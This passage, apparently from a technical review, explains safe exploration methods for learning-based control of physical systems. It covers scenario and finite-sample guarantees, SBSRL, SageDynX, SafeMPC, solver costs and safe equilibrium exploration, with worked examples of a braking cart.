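With probability at least 1 − δ over the draws, the design then fails in at most a fraction α of cases. In one of their examples, k is 3, α is 1 per cent and δ is 10⁻¹⁰, which requires 5,206 samples. Reducing δ to 10⁻²⁰ would less than double that number. The formula does not include the number of uncertain quantities.

In *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States*, Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to learned dynamics. They sample future trajectories from the model's distribution given the data, optimise the actions against these samples, and derive a guarantee for the constraints.

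The difficulty for safe exploration is that α is a share of the functions in the sampled distribution, whereas the real cart has one fixed friction curve. If that curve is among the 1 per cent for which the plan fails, the plan fails every time. This is unlikely if the prior describes such carts well, but the theorem can't be used to check whether it does. Campi and colleagues note that the distribution sometimes expresses only the importance the designer attaches to each case, and then α is not a failure rate for the real system. The theorem also requires the planning problem to be convex, and nonlinear dynamics usually make it non-convex.

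The samples can also come from measured errors. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) record a controller's one-step prediction errors as it runs and add randomly chosen ones to its later predictions. In simulations of a Boeing 747 and of two connected water tanks, this greatly reduced constraint violations compared with the standard controller. The method doesn't assume a shape for the error distribution, but errors recorded at 0.5 m/s may be a poor guide to errors at 2 m/s. An adaptive version keeps collecting errors, but it must enter a new region before it can collect them there. The method also draws each step's error independently, so it loses the correlation between steps that sampling whole functions preserves.

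### How many samples are enough

In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) treat the real function as fixed, dropping the assumption that it comes from the sampled distribution. They assume only the complexity limit B that the theorem for β also needs, and bound the chance that a single draw lies within a distance ζ of the real function at every input.

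The bound has two parts. A draw stays within ζ of the GP's own mean everywhere with probability exp(−φ(ζ)), which mathematicians call the *small-ball probability*. The exponent φ depends on the kernel and grows as ζ shrinks. The real function is not the mean, however, and moving the target away from the mean lowers the probability, at worst by a factor of exp(−B²/2). If the model has a separate GP for each of n state variables, all n must be close in the same draw, so their probabilities multiply. One draw therefore succeeds with probability at least

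p = exp(−n (B²/2 + φ(ζ)))

All M draws fail with probability at most (1 − p)ᴹ. To keep this below δ, the learner needs

M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−n (B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

This version applies to functions drawn before the learner has any data. For a GP already conditioned on data, the 2025 theorem replaces B²/2 with a constant computable from the measurements.

When δ = 0.05, B = 1 and φ = 3, a draw of one unknown function stays near the mean with probability 0.050. The shift reduces this to 0.030, so the learner needs 98 draws. With four unknown functions, all four must be close at once. The probability of this is 0.030⁴, or about 8 in 10 million, so the learner needs about 3.6 million draws.

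Here too, greater confidence takes relatively few extra draws. With one unknown function, cutting δ a hundredfold raises the number of draws only from 98 to 248. Greater closeness can take many more, especially when there are more unknown functions. If a smaller ζ raises φ from 3 to 4, the number rises from 98 to 269 with one unknown function, and from 3.6 million to 197 million with four.

A good prior model greatly reduces the number of draws needed, because n needs to count only the unknown parts of the dynamics. The cart has two state variables, but mechanics gives the change in position, so only the friction needs sampling. Smoother dynamics also require fewer draws. For the squared exponential kernel, φ grows no faster than a power of log(1/ζ). For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the bound is a power of 1/ζ, so the number of draws can grow exponentially as the learner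 requires closer draws.

Functions drawn from a GP are almost always too rough to meet the complexity limit that the theorem places on the real function. The proof still holds because one draw only has to be close to the real function in value, not equally smooth.

### A reachable set made of sampled trajectories

Prajapat and colleagues turn this result into a bound on where the system can go. They roll the plan out in every sampled function and put a ball around each predicted state. In simplified form, the radius of the balls grows as

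r′ = L r + ζ + w

where L limits how strongly the real dynamics can amplify a deviation and w is a hard limit on the disturbance. If one sample is within ζ of the real dynamics, the real state stays inside the balls around that sample's trajectory. The union of the balls over all samples therefore contains the real trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ.

The radius still grows exponentially when L is above 1, as it does for the ellipsoids, but from a much smaller error. With L = 1.2 and no disturbances, reducing the error per step from 0.1 to 0.002 shrinks the radius after twenty steps from 18.67 to 0.37.

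A controller that replans at every step has to discard some sampled functions. Suppose a plan is safe in all M functions, but after one action the cart is going faster than some of them predicted. In each function, the rest of the plan was shown to be safe only from the state that function predicted, not from the cart's actual state. If a function's prediction was far off, the old plan may now break a constraint in that function. The controller therefore removes every function whose old and new predictions differ by more than a set threshold, which is large enough that a function within ζ of the truth is never removed.

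Prajapat and colleagues prove that under this rule, if a plan exists at the start, then with probability at least 1 − δ a plan exists at every later step and the system never breaks a constraint. Their proof assumes a known limit on the disturbances and a final set of states that one fixed action keeps safe in all the sampled functions. Koller and colleagues could not prove for SafeMPC that a plan exists at every later step.

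In Prajapat and colleagues' first test, a simulated car changed lanes sharply over 51 steps, about three seconds. The GP learned three unknown functions from 45 measurements. The researchers computed the reachable set with 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples. The set narrowed with each increase and, with enough samples, fitted within the track. The 2018 ellipsoids were already extremely wide after 14 steps and soon became too large to compute. The steering commands came from an optimisation with the true dynamics, so the experiment tested prediction but not control.

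The second test did close the loop, using a simulated pendulum that had to come to rest upright without exceeding a speed limit. One function was unknown, and 36 measurements were available. For a failure probability of 0.1 per cent, 70 samples were enough, and the pendulum stayed within its limits in the reported run. By the formula, 70 samples suffice only if each has at least a 9 per cent chance of being close, so the data had already determined the function well. In both tests, the small-ball probability was estimated by counting how many samples stayed near the mean, because the theoretical bounds on φ contain an unspecified constant.

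### SBSRL: the same cost limit in every sampled model

Vignola, Lee and colleagues, in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the sample bound to policies with a limit on expected cost. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M functions once, before learning starts. In each episode it looks for the policy with the highest reward under the mean model, subject to

J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled function f_m

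The margin Δ covers the difference in expected cost between the real system and a sample within ζ of it:

Δ = ζ √n T² C_max / s

Here T is the number of steps in an episode, C_max is the highest possible cost of one step, and s is the standard deviation of the system's noise. An error of ζ in each of n state variables shifts the predicted next state by at most ζ√n. If this shift is small compared with the noise, the real and predicted next states have nearly the same distribution, and the expected cost of the rest of the episode changes by at most ζ√n/s times T·C_max. Adding up these changes over T steps gives the formula.

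The learner can choose between drawing more samples and being more cautious. The table assumes one state variable, episodes of ten steps, C_max = 1, s = 0.1 and a cost limit of 5, with δ = 0.05 and B = 1 as before. It also assumes values of φ that rise by 1 each time ζ halves.

| Closeness ζ | φ(ζ) | Samples needed | Margin Δ | Limit after tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 3 | 98 | 4 | 1 |
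| 0.002 | 4 | 269 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 732 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.0005 | 6 | 1,992 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With four state variables, every margin doubles. The first row then requires 3.6 million samples, and no policy can qualify because the margin of 8 exceeds the limit. The second row requires 197 million samples and leaves a limit of 1. Longer episodes also increase the margin, which becomes a hundred times larger with ten times as many steps.

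The proof requires an initial policy whose expected cost is below the limit by more than the margin for every function within the prior bounds. The expected cost then stays within the limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ covers the chance that no sample is close enough, and the other covers the chance that the GP's error bounds fail. This guarantee is weaker in one respect than the replanning controller's, which covers every step of the real run, but it allows unbounded Gaussian noise.

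### Clipping the samples as data arrive

Functions drawn before any data is collected include some extreme ones, and a policy that has to satisfy the constraints under all of them will be cautious. To make the functions less extreme, SBSRL updates the GP after each episode and clips them, moving any values outside the new error bounds to the nearest bound.

Suppose a sampled curve gives a friction of 0.9 m/s² at a speed of 1 m/s, and new data narrow the bounds at that speed to 0.4 and 0.6. Clipping the curve to these bounds changes its value to 0.6. If the true value is 0.5, the error shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. As long as the bounds contain the true value, clipping can never move a sample further from it, so a sample that starts within ζ of the truth stays within ζ. Earlier bounds also still apply, so the policy known to be safe at the start remains acceptable throughout.

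The learner could also draw fresh functions from the updated GP in each episode. These would usually be closer to the true function, so fewer might be enough. But each new set might contain no function close to the true one, so the learner has to divide δ among all the episodes.

### Exploration as a constraint

ActSafe explores before it pursues reward, and SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty. Vignola and colleagues argue that such bonuses need careful tuning, because the learner may explore irrelevant places or stop exploring too soon. SBSRL leaves the reward alone and adds a second constraint:

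J_σ(π) ≥ d_σ

J_σ is the sum of the model's standard deviations along the trajectory that the mean model predicts, and d_σ is a threshold. If J_σ already reaches d_σ under the policy with the highest reward, the constraint has no effect. Otherwise the learner has to choose a safe policy from which it will learn more.

Eventually no safe policy can reach the threshold, and the algorithm stops exploring. This is a sensible time to stop because the same sum limits how wrong the model can be about a policy's reward:

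error in predicted reward ≤ (G T β / s) × J_σ

where G is the highest possible reward or cost per step. The theory sets d_σ = ε s / (2 G T β). Once every safe policy falls below this value, the model predicts the reward of each to within ε/2. Choosing the best policy according to the model can then cost at most ε in real reward. The number of episodes needed grows with 1/ε² and with the cube of the information gain.

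The comparison covers only policies that the learner can reach from its starting point through gradual changes that are all safe. If a car can safely pass an obstacle on either side, but every policy in between would hit it, a learner that starts with a policy of passing on the left may never be able to certify one that passes on the right.

With G = 1, T = 10, β = 3, s = 0.1 and ε = 0.6, the theoretical threshold d_σ is only 0.001 for the whole episode, or an average standard deviation of 0.0001 per step. In their experiments, Vignola and colleagues set the threshold by hand and kept it fixed. When it was too high, no policy could meet it, so the algorithm soon dropped the constraint and maximized reward alone. Learning took longer when the threshold was very low.

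### Tests with Gaussian processes

In simulation, the learner had to swing up a pendulum within limits on speed and a cart-pole within limits on position. Each test used five random seeds. SBSRL came close to the best possible reward and satisfied the constraint in every episode on both tasks. A version that applied the constraint only to the mean model violated it on both. On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe, which spent their first three or five episodes only exploring.

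These runs used M = 30, chosen to match the amount of computation ActSafe uses. With the illustrative values of B and φ above, the guaranteed probability that 30 draws include a close one is about 60 per cent for one state variable and 0.0025 per cent for four. The sample bound is a worst case, and the results suggest that far fewer functions can be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't apply to these runs. The planner also used fixed penalties for breaking the constraints, so it could in principle have selected a plan that broke them if the reward was high enough.

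More surprisingly, the main tests didn't use whole functions. They drew a new error at every step, as in the TS1 scheme of Chua and colleagues, because this is faster and matches what ActSafe does. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover it. They also compared it with two versions that did use whole functions:

| Sampling method | Pendulum reward | Cart-pole reward | Violations |
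|---|---|---|---|
| Functions drawn once, then clipped | −190.3 | −274.8 | none |
| New functions each episode, then clipped | −195.6 | −275.1 | small, on cart-pole |
| New error at every step | −185.5 | −274.8 | none |

A single bad seed out of five could explain the violation figures for the second method. The differences are too small to rank the methods, and they don't show that independent errors would be harmless on other tasks.

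### Five networks on a race car

SBSRL also has a version for larger problems that uses an ensemble of five neural networks. It estimates each policy's expected cost under each network and requires all five estimates to stay within the limit.

They tested this version on the race car and tyre obstacles that Wendl and colleagues used for SOOPER. The learner first trained on 25,000 steps recorded under a safe but mediocre policy, which is about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps a second. It then learned on the car for 75 episodes, and the group repeated the experiment with three seeds. The reward rose above that of the starting policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. A version that used the mean of the five cost estimates had higher costs during training.

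The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres, so an episode could count as safe despite a collision. We can also learn little about rare failures from three seeds.

The safety proof does not apply to the ensemble. It requires one sampled function to be close to the true function, and no known formula gives the probability that one of five trained networks will be that close. In the cart example, a plan that is safe for all five networks allows 1.18 m to stop from 2 m/s, but a cart with the weakest plausible friction needs 1.25 m. More networks would help only if some of them predicted weaker braking, and networks trained on the same data may all be wrong in the same way.

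Vignola and colleagues therefore describe the ensemble version as a heuristic. They ran it in simulation 25 times on each of five tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot. It stayed within the cost limits during online learning and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SOOPER. However, every run began with a recorded dataset, and the policy that collected it could be unsafe. On the cart-pole, five networks were enough to stay within the limit, while larger ensembles stayed further below it but earned slightly less reward.

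## What repeated prediction costs and what it buys

The race car in the last experiment needed only one pass through a policy network for each action, because the learner made its predictions between episodes. A planner that predicts again before every action has only milliseconds for each prediction. It also relies on a new prediction each time, so it is more likely to rely on a wrong one at some point in a long run.

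### Counting the model queries

Most of a planner's computing time goes into querying the dynamics model. The number of queries per second is

replanning rate × solver iterations × horizon × sampled models

Suppose the cart's planner makes 10 plans a second, its solver improves each plan 10 times, and each plan covers 20 steps. This takes 2,000 queries a second with one model and 100,000 with 50 sampled models.

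Each query takes more computation as the amount of data grows. According to Wang and Zhang, an exact Gaussian process (GP) with n measurements needs about n operations for the mean and n² for the variance. If the cart stores every measurement, it has 1,000 of them after 100 seconds, and each variance takes about a million operations. One model then needs 2 billion operations a second, and 50 sampled models need 100 billion. After 1,000 seconds, both figures are a hundred times higher. Nearly all of this computation goes into tracking uncertainty, so a controller that followed only the mean prediction would avoid it.

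Preparing the GP for new data takes about n³ operations for n measurements, or a billion for 1,000. If the program started from scratch after every measurement, preparation would take five times as many operations as one model's queries. Most programs instead update the previous result, which takes about n² operations.

Koller and colleagues found that computing the variance of the Gaussian process (GP) along the planned trajectories took most of SafeMPC's computation time. In the quadrotor simulation by Dubied and colleagues, GP evaluations took almost 90 per cent of the solver's time.

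Some of these queries can run in parallel. *L4acados* (Lahr, Näf and colleagues, 2024) describes software that connects machine-learning models to a fast solver. In each iteration, the program sends all the steps of the current plan to the model at once, so computation time need not grow in proportion to the horizon. The iterations still have to run one after another because each starts from the result of the last.

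### Risk that adds up over plans

If each plan has its own small chance of relying on a wrong prediction, these chances can add up over a run, just as the risks of single steps do. At ten plans a second, the cart's planner makes 10,000 plans in under 17 minutes. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, it can allow each plan a risk of only 5 in a million. For a Gaussian prediction, this raises the margin from the 1.64 standard deviations needed for a single plan to about 4.4. A million plans, or 28 hours of driving, would need 5.3.

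If nobody knows how long the run will last, the learner can give the k-th plan a risk of

0.05 × 6/(π²k²)

These shares add up to 5 per cent over infinitely many plans. The multiplier starts at 1.9 and reaches 6.2 at the 10,000th plan, so the system slowly becomes more cautious as it runs.

Risks this small are hard to verify. An engineer would need to test about 600,000 independent plans without a failure to confirm with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 plans in a million fail.

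Adding up the risks is also too pessimistic, because consecutive plans for the cart rely on the same friction curve at almost the same speeds. With a bound that holds for all inputs and all times at once, the total risk doesn't grow with the number of plans.

The price is a larger confidence multiplier β. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, present SageDynX, an algorithm that learns the dynamics and performs a task in one continuous run. They use

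β = B + √(ln det(I + K/λ²) + 2 ln(p/δ))

where B is the limit on the function's complexity, K holds the kernel values between the measured inputs, λ² is the noise variance and p is the number of unknown functions. Dubied and colleagues use nearly the same formula. The older one in SafeMPC depends on the most information that any dataset of a given size could carry, while the determinant here measures the information in the data the learner actually has. (The constants differ too, so the resulting values are not directly comparable.)

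For one unknown function with B = 1, a prior standard deviation of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, β is 3.4 before any data. It rises to 4.9 after 100 measurements at a single speed, and to 22.6 after 100 measurements at inputs so far apart that they are uncorrelated. So β grows with the variety of the data, however many plans the learner makes. In the single-speed case, dividing the risk among plans gives a smaller multiplier than β for roughly the first 100,000 plans, or almost three hours of driving. But this Gaussian multiplier is valid only if the real friction curve is a typical draw from the GP, whereas β requires only the limit B.

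The last case also shows how loose the theoretical error bound can be. The standard deviation at each measured input is about 0.1, so the formula gives a bound of about 2.25. But B = 1 already limits the function to between −1 and 1, so the bound adds no information. This looseness helps explain why experimenters set β by hand.

The same choice arises for planners that use sampled functions. Prajapat and colleagues drew 70 functions for their pendulum, and these cover the whole run with a total failure probability of 0.1 per cent. If the controller drew new functions for each of 10,000 plans, each draw could have a failure probability of only 1 in 10 million to keep the same total, and by the same formula it would need roughly 160 functions. The extra computation is manageable, but a new set of functions might also rule out the old plan, and the proof that a plan always exists would fail.

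### Updating the model less often

A learner can save time by updating its model only at the end of each episode, as Koller and colleagues did in their cart-pole experiments. But each version of the model then has to be right at 100 inputs instead of two.

If each version is allowed a 0.1 per cent probability of failure, the Gaussian multiplier rises from 3.3 with two inputs per version to 4.3 with 100. But less frequent updates also produce fewer versions. Over eight episodes of 50 steps, the learner relies on 800 inputs in total, however often it updates. If it divides a total risk of 5 per cent evenly among them, the multiplier is about 3.8 for both update schedules.

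Late updates also cause a problem because the model's errors influence which inputs come next. If the cart brakes less than the model predicted, it is still moving fast, so the next plan needs predictions at high speeds, where the model was just wrong. An updated model would account for this error. The old model gives the same standard deviation as before, but the usual Gaussian probability no longer applies, because the new inputs depend on data that the model does not contain.

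A bound that holds at all inputs simultaneously avoids this problem, because it applies however the learner chose an input. Late updates then leave the guarantee intact and only make the learner plan with wider error bands than its data justify.

### What a new plan gains

Planning again helps even if the model stays the same, because a measured state replaces a predicted one. Suppose the cart starts full braking at 2 m/s. It actually needs 1 m to stop, but the friction is uncertain, so the plan has to reserve 1.25 m. The plan predicts a speed between 0.75 and 1.2 m/s after half a second. At that point, the measured speed is 1.0 m/s and the measured distance travelled is 0.75 m. Even with the weakest plausible friction, the cart now needs only another 0.31 m to stop. The total is 1.06 m, which is 19 cm less than the plan first reserved.

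The same measurements can also improve the model. If they show that full braking will slow the cart by at least 1.9 m/s² from here on, the remaining distance falls to 0.26 m and the total to 1.01 m. In this example, measuring the state reduces the total more than improving the model does, but the cart can use the better model again on every later approach.

To test the value of new data, Prajapat and colleagues ran SageDynX on a simulated drone tracing a heart shape and on a simulated racing car. They measured how far each system strayed from the path of a controller that knew the true dynamics. The total deviation over the run was about ten times smaller with SageDynX than with either a planner that never updated its model or a learner that only explored during an initial phase, which lasted 500 steps on the drone.

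SafeMPC can also fall back on the stored return plan when the solver runs out of time, so a slow computer makes the system perform worse but does not make it unsafe.

But the cart keeps moving while the solver works. At 2 m/s it covers 20 cm in 100 ms, so a plan that starts from the last measured position is out of date before it takes effect. The solver can instead start from a prediction of where the cart will be when the plan is ready, and allow for error in that prediction. Alternatively, it can do most of the calculation before the measurement arrives, which L4acados supports. In a simulated race with 400 stored measurements, this preparation took 9.5 ms and the part that needed the new state took 2.4 ms.

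### Storing less data

The simplest way to reduce the computation per query is to limit the number of measurements. Koller and colleagues capped their GP at 150 measurements and kept the ones with the highest variance. Eight episodes of 50 steps produce 400 measurements, so by the n² rule the cap reduced the computation for each variance query by a factor of about seven.

The guarantee depends on how the program chooses the data. Dubied and colleagues use an error bound that requires each dataset to contain all the earlier ones. A program that stops adding data at a limit meets this requirement and loses only the improvement that further data would have brought. Their quadrotor controller did this, with a limit of 200 points. A program that discards old points to make room for new ones does not meet the requirement, so their theorem does not cover it. Nor does the theorem cover SafeMPC's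 selection by variance if a point selected for one model can be missing from the next.

Sparse GPs summarise the data with m artificial points, called inducing points. According to Wang and Zhang, a query takes about m operations for the mean and about m² for the variance. Replacing 1,000 measurements with 50 inducing points would therefore cut the operations for a variance query by a factor of 400. However, the error theorems apply to the exact GP. A sparse GP has a different mean and variance, so the guarantee holds only if a bound on the difference is added to the error band.

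The saving can also disappear in practice. Lahr and colleagues tried ten inducing points, which their program repositioned along the predicted path before each plan. Planning took 35.5 ms, compared with 11.9 ms for the exact GP with all 400 measurements. They suggest this is because the program could prepare the exact GP in advance but had to redo part of the preparation whenever the inducing points moved.

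### Fixing the margins while the solver runs

The safety margins in a plan depend on the predicted covariances, which depend on the planned actions, so an exact solver has to treat every covariance as an unknown. A system with 39 state variables has 780 different variances and covariances at each step. *Zero-Order Optimization for Gaussian Process-based Model Predictive Control* (2022) reports that the computation this approach requires grows with the sixth power of the number of state variables, so doubling that number requires 64 times as much computation.

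*Zero-order optimisation* avoids this by alternating between two calculations:

1. Predict the covariances along the current plan and work out the margins.
2. Keep these margins fixed and improve the plan.

The method is so named because the solver uses the values of the margins but ignores how they change with the actions. In a test on a chain of masses with 39 state variables, this made each solver iteration about 1,000 times faster. *Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the same method.

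Once the plan stops changing, the margins match it, so it satisfies the tightened constraints. But the method gives up optimality, because the solver cannot account for how a different action would make the predictions more certain. Lahr and colleagues observed this in a miniature race car whose GP had no data. The car slowed down only because the large margins forced it to stay near the centre line.

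The method therefore preserves whatever guarantee the original planning problem had. In L4acados that guarantee is limited because the planner uses tangent-based Gaussian predictions and a chance constraint at each step. Other researchers have used zero-order optimisation in robust MPC, where the margins cover every permitted disturbance.

Stopping the solver early is riskier. Many fast controllers perform only one iteration per action and improve the plan gradually as the system moves. The margins are then the ones computed for the previous plan, and the new plan may slightly violate its constraints. The safety theorems cover only plans that satisfy all their constraints. A controller could address this by predicting the unfinished plan's trajectory once more, checking it against the constraints, and using the old plan if the new one fails.

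Lahr and colleagues measured how much early stopping saves in a simulated miniature race. The controller acted 30 times a second, so it had 33 ms to compute each plan. The basic model overestimated the tyres' grip, and a GP learned the correction. Each run covered 100 seconds of racing.

| Planner | Measurements | Time per plan | Laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model, one iteration | none | 6.0 ms | 20.4, left the track |
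| GP, one iteration | 0 | 6.6 ms | 15.7 |
| GP, one iteration | 400 | 11.9 ms | 19.4 |
| GP, one iteration, learning while driving | up to 100 | 16.5 ms | 17.2 |
| GP, solved to convergence | 400 | 238.9 ms | 20.1 |
| True model, one iteration | none | 5.9 ms | 20.3 |

Solving each plan to convergence took 20 times as long and gained less than one lap. Full convergence was far too slow for the real car, so the group ran that simulation at 1.5 per cent of normal speed. Learning while driving was feasible up to about 100 measurements. All the GP planners stayed on the track, but the group had also added a fixed safety margin to allow for delays and unfinished optimisation.

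### Solver times in recent systems

The next table compares the times with the interval between actions to show whether each system could keep up with its own task. The times are not a ranking of the methods, because the computers and tasks differ.

| System | Test | Computing time | Time between actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lahr and colleagues, 136 measurements | Full-size car, lane change at 30 km/h | 8.2 ms per plan | 20 ms |
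| Prajapat and colleagues, SageDynX, 15 sampled models | Simulated car | 32.0 ms per plan | 60 ms |
| Dubied and colleagues, up to 10 GPs | Simulated quadrotor | 89.1 ms per iteration | 150 ms |
| Prajapat and colleagues, finite-sample controller, 70 functions | Simulated pendulum | 104.6 ms per iteration | 15 ms |

Only the first row comes from a real vehicle, and that controller has the weakest guarantee of the four. Its target was a 95 per cent probability of staying on the path, based on approximate Gaussian predictions. The pendulum controller has a proof for the whole run, but it was about seven times too slow for real time, even with one iteration per step and a powerful graphics processor. The simulation results don't show this delay because the simulation pauses while the solver runs.

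SageDynX ran fast enough to control its car while planning 31 steps ahead, which means 465 predicted steps per solver iteration. It helped that the car's model was a weighted sum of nine fixed functions, because the computation needed to query such a model does not grow with the number of measurements, as it does for an exact GP. The group also left out the constraint tightening that the theory requires for a finite number of samples. They chose the number of samples by checking that it covered the reachable set well, and saw no violations. The 32 ms is therefore the time for a simplified version of the algorithm, without the full guarantee.

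### Planning only when there is something to learn

A planner doesn't have to run at every step. In theory, SageDynX follows its current plan until it has collected at least one measurement at a point where the model's error band is wider than a set threshold. It then updates the model and plans again from the system's current state, without first returning to the safe set. If it finds nothing informative within reach, it follows its last plan back to the safe set and starts again from there.

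The guarantee holds through these pauses because SageDynX, like the controller by Dubied and colleagues, keeps its earlier error bounds after an update. The rest of the old plan therefore remains safe, and the learner can follow it to the safe set.

A learner that plans less often reacts to surprises later. In the braking example, a cart that followed its first plan to the end would never use the 19 cm that the measurement freed. Planning less often has a larger effect when the system is noisy, since the predicted sets have to cover all the disturbances until the next plan.

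In the experiments, Prajapat and colleagues used fixed schedules instead of a threshold. They planned at every step for the car, every second step for the drone and every fifth step for a pendulum. These tests show that planning at intervals can work, but not how much computation a threshold would save.

### Replacing the planner with a network

A neural network can learn to imitate a planner. Engineers run the planner in many simulated states, record its first action in each, and train the network to reproduce these actions. During operation, one pass through the network replaces the planner's optimisation.

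The planner's guarantee doesn't carry over to the network, because the network will not reproduce every action exactly. Suppose its braking command can be up to 0.05 m/s² weaker than the planner's. Full braking could then slow the cart by only 1.55 m/s² instead of 1.6 m/s², increasing the stopping distance from 2 m/s from 1.25 m to 1.29 m. If the planner had left an extra 4 cm for stopping when it produced the training data, the network would be safe. Choosing this margin requires a limit on the network's error in every state the cart might reach, and testing a finite number of states does not establish such a limit without further assumptions. Koller and colleagues discuss an early attempt to approximate constrained control with learning methods, which was limited to linear systems with known dynamics.

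A network trained to imitate the planner also gains nothing from data collected during operation until someone retrains it. After a model update, it still reproduces the old planner's decisions, which remain safe if the old error bounds were correct.

Training a policy between episodes, as in SOOPER and SBSRL, also moves the planning offline, and the learner makes far fewer decisions that could go wrong. If it checks 75 policies, one per episode, and divides a total risk of 5 per cent among them, the Gaussian multiplier is 3.2 instead of the 4.4 for 10,000 plans. The theorems for SOOPER and SBSRL don't need this division because their bounds hold for all episodes at once. But they limit only expected cost, so the faster policy has a weaker guarantee than SafeMPC's. The policy also isn't updated with new data until the episode ends.

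A predictive safety filter can restore the constraint at every step for either kind of network. If the filter has to search for a return plan each time, the search uses up most of the computing time saved. Goodall's recovery check takes less computation because it predicts only the network's next action followed by the backup controller, with no optimisation. For the cart, with ten decisions a second and a horizon of 20 steps, this reduces model queries from 2,000 a second to 200. The check rejects some actions that a full search would allow, because the backup controller may fail to return from a state where a better sequence of actions would succeed.

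## How prediction accuracy decides how far exploration can go

Every safety check described so far rejects some safe actions because it has to allow for errors the model might make. A more accurate model needs smaller allowances, so more actions pass the check. The learner can then try actions it had to avoid before, and the data from them make the model even more accurate.

Suppose the cart must always be able to stop within 0.9 m. Before any measurements, the learner has to assume the weakest plausible braking, 1.6 m/s², which limits its speed to 1.70 m/s. It drives at that speed, brakes fully, and finds that the cart slows by 2.0 m/s² at every speed up to 1.70 m/s. The learner has no measurements at higher speeds, so for the next run it assumes 1.6 m/s² until the cart has slowed to 1.70 m/s, and 2.0 m/s² from there. This raises the speed limit to 1.86 m/s. The next two rounds raise it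 to 1.89 and 1.896 m/s, and later ones bring it ever closer to 1.897 m/s, the limit for someone who knew the true braking from the start.

If the measurements are too noisy for the learner ever to rule out braking as weak as 1.9 m/s², the same process ends at 1.85 m/s.

### How many steps a return plan should have

A return plan with more steps lets the learner go further from the safe set, but it also gives the predicted sets more time to grow. Koller and colleagues measured this trade-off on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor has to balance upright. Beyond a certain angle, the motor cannot stop the pendulum from falling. The prior model was a linear approximation around the upright position, with no friction and too small a mass. The learner began with 25 measurements from inside the safe set, and its only goal was to learn the dynamics. Only the requirement to return to the safe set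 kept the pendulum from falling.

The group scored each run by its *information gain*, a measure of how much a set of measurements can reduce a model's uncertainty. For a Gaussian process (GP) with one output it is

½ ln(1 + σ₁²/λ²) + ½ ln(1 + σ₂²/λ²) + …

where σᵢ is the model's standard deviation at the i-th input just before that measurement, and λ² is the noise variance. With a standard deviation of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the first measurement adds 2.31 to the total. Repeating it at the same input adds only 0.34, so the learner has to keep finding new places to measure.

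In one experiment, the learner could reset the pendulum to any state before each of 300 measurements. It searched for the state and action about which the model was most uncertain, considering only those from which it could plan a return to the safe set in a given number of steps. With one-step plans, it could go only one step outside the safe set, so its measurements clustered near the upright position and the information gain soon levelled off. Five-step plans restricted the search too much at first because the last predicted set was often too large to fit inside the safe set. Four-step plans gave the best result. The learner generally gathered more information early on with shorter plans, but longer ones overtook them later.

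A second experiment ran for 200 steps without resets. Three-step and four-step plans had gathered similar amounts of information after 50 steps, but by step 200 the four-step plans were clearly ahead, with five-step plans slightly behind them. Adding a five-step performance plan that targeted uncertain states beyond the return plan considerably increased the information gain for every horizon except one step.

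To see why the best horizon lengthens as the model improves, suppose errors grow by a factor of 1.2 per step and the last predicted set fits inside the safe set only if its radius is at most 1.

| New error per step | Longest return plan that fits |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 steps |
| 0.1 | 6 steps |
| 0.05 | 8 steps |
| 0.025 | 12 steps |

A learner that starts by trying to plan six steps ahead with a prediction error of 0.2 finds no plan, but if it still plans only three steps ahead after the error has fallen to 0.025, it stays much closer to the safe set than necessary. Koller and colleagues suggest lengthening the planning horizon whenever the information gain levels off, or letting the planner choose the horizon at each step.

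The number of steps matters partly because SafeMPC checks only whether the *last* predicted set lies in the safe set. A plan that returns to the safe set after three steps can still fail a five-step test if the predicted set becomes too large to fit in the safe set over the remaining two. A planner that accepted a return at any step would avoid this problem. The result that four steps are best applies to this pendulum, with β fixed at 2 and a backup controller designed from the true equations.

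### Where the expansion ends

Yang and colleagues study the point at which exploration can go no further. Their method, Safe Equilibrium Exploration (SEE), represents the dynamics with an *uncertain model*, which gives a set of possible next states for each state-action pair. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the constraint and every possible next state also appears with at least one action. A learner that starts in the zone can therefore stay in it forever. The zone contains pairs rather than states because some states are safe only with certain actions. For a cart moving at its speed limit near the stop, the only safe action may be full braking.

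SEE alternates between two updates:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Try every pair in the zone and replace its set of possible next states with the one observed. Then delete the possible next states outside the zone that conflict with these observations and a Lipschitz bound, which limits how quickly the outcome can change from one pair to the next.

Each model update can only shrink the sets of possible next states. A zone that was feasible under the old model stays feasible under the new one because fewer outcomes are possible, so the zone can only grow. On a finite grid, the process must therefore stop after finitely many rounds. Yang and colleagues call the result an *equilibrium*, in which the zone is the largest that the model permits and the model is as certain as data from the zone can make it.

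To find the zone, SEE calculates how soon a violation could happen if the learner acts as well as possible and the uncertain outcomes turn out as badly as possible. If this takes N steps, the pair gets the value gᴺ, where g is a number below 1. Pairs from which the learner can always avoid a violation get the value 0, and these pairs make up the zone. With g = 0.9, take a cart moving at 2 m/s with 0.9 m left. Under the weakest plausible friction it crashes on the sixth step even with full braking, so the value for full braking is 0.9⁶, or 0.53. The program starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the rule

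value of a pair = g × the highest, over possible next states, of the lowest value over actions there

with a value of 1 wherever the state already breaks the constraint. The error in the guess shrinks by at least a factor of g each time, so the values converge.

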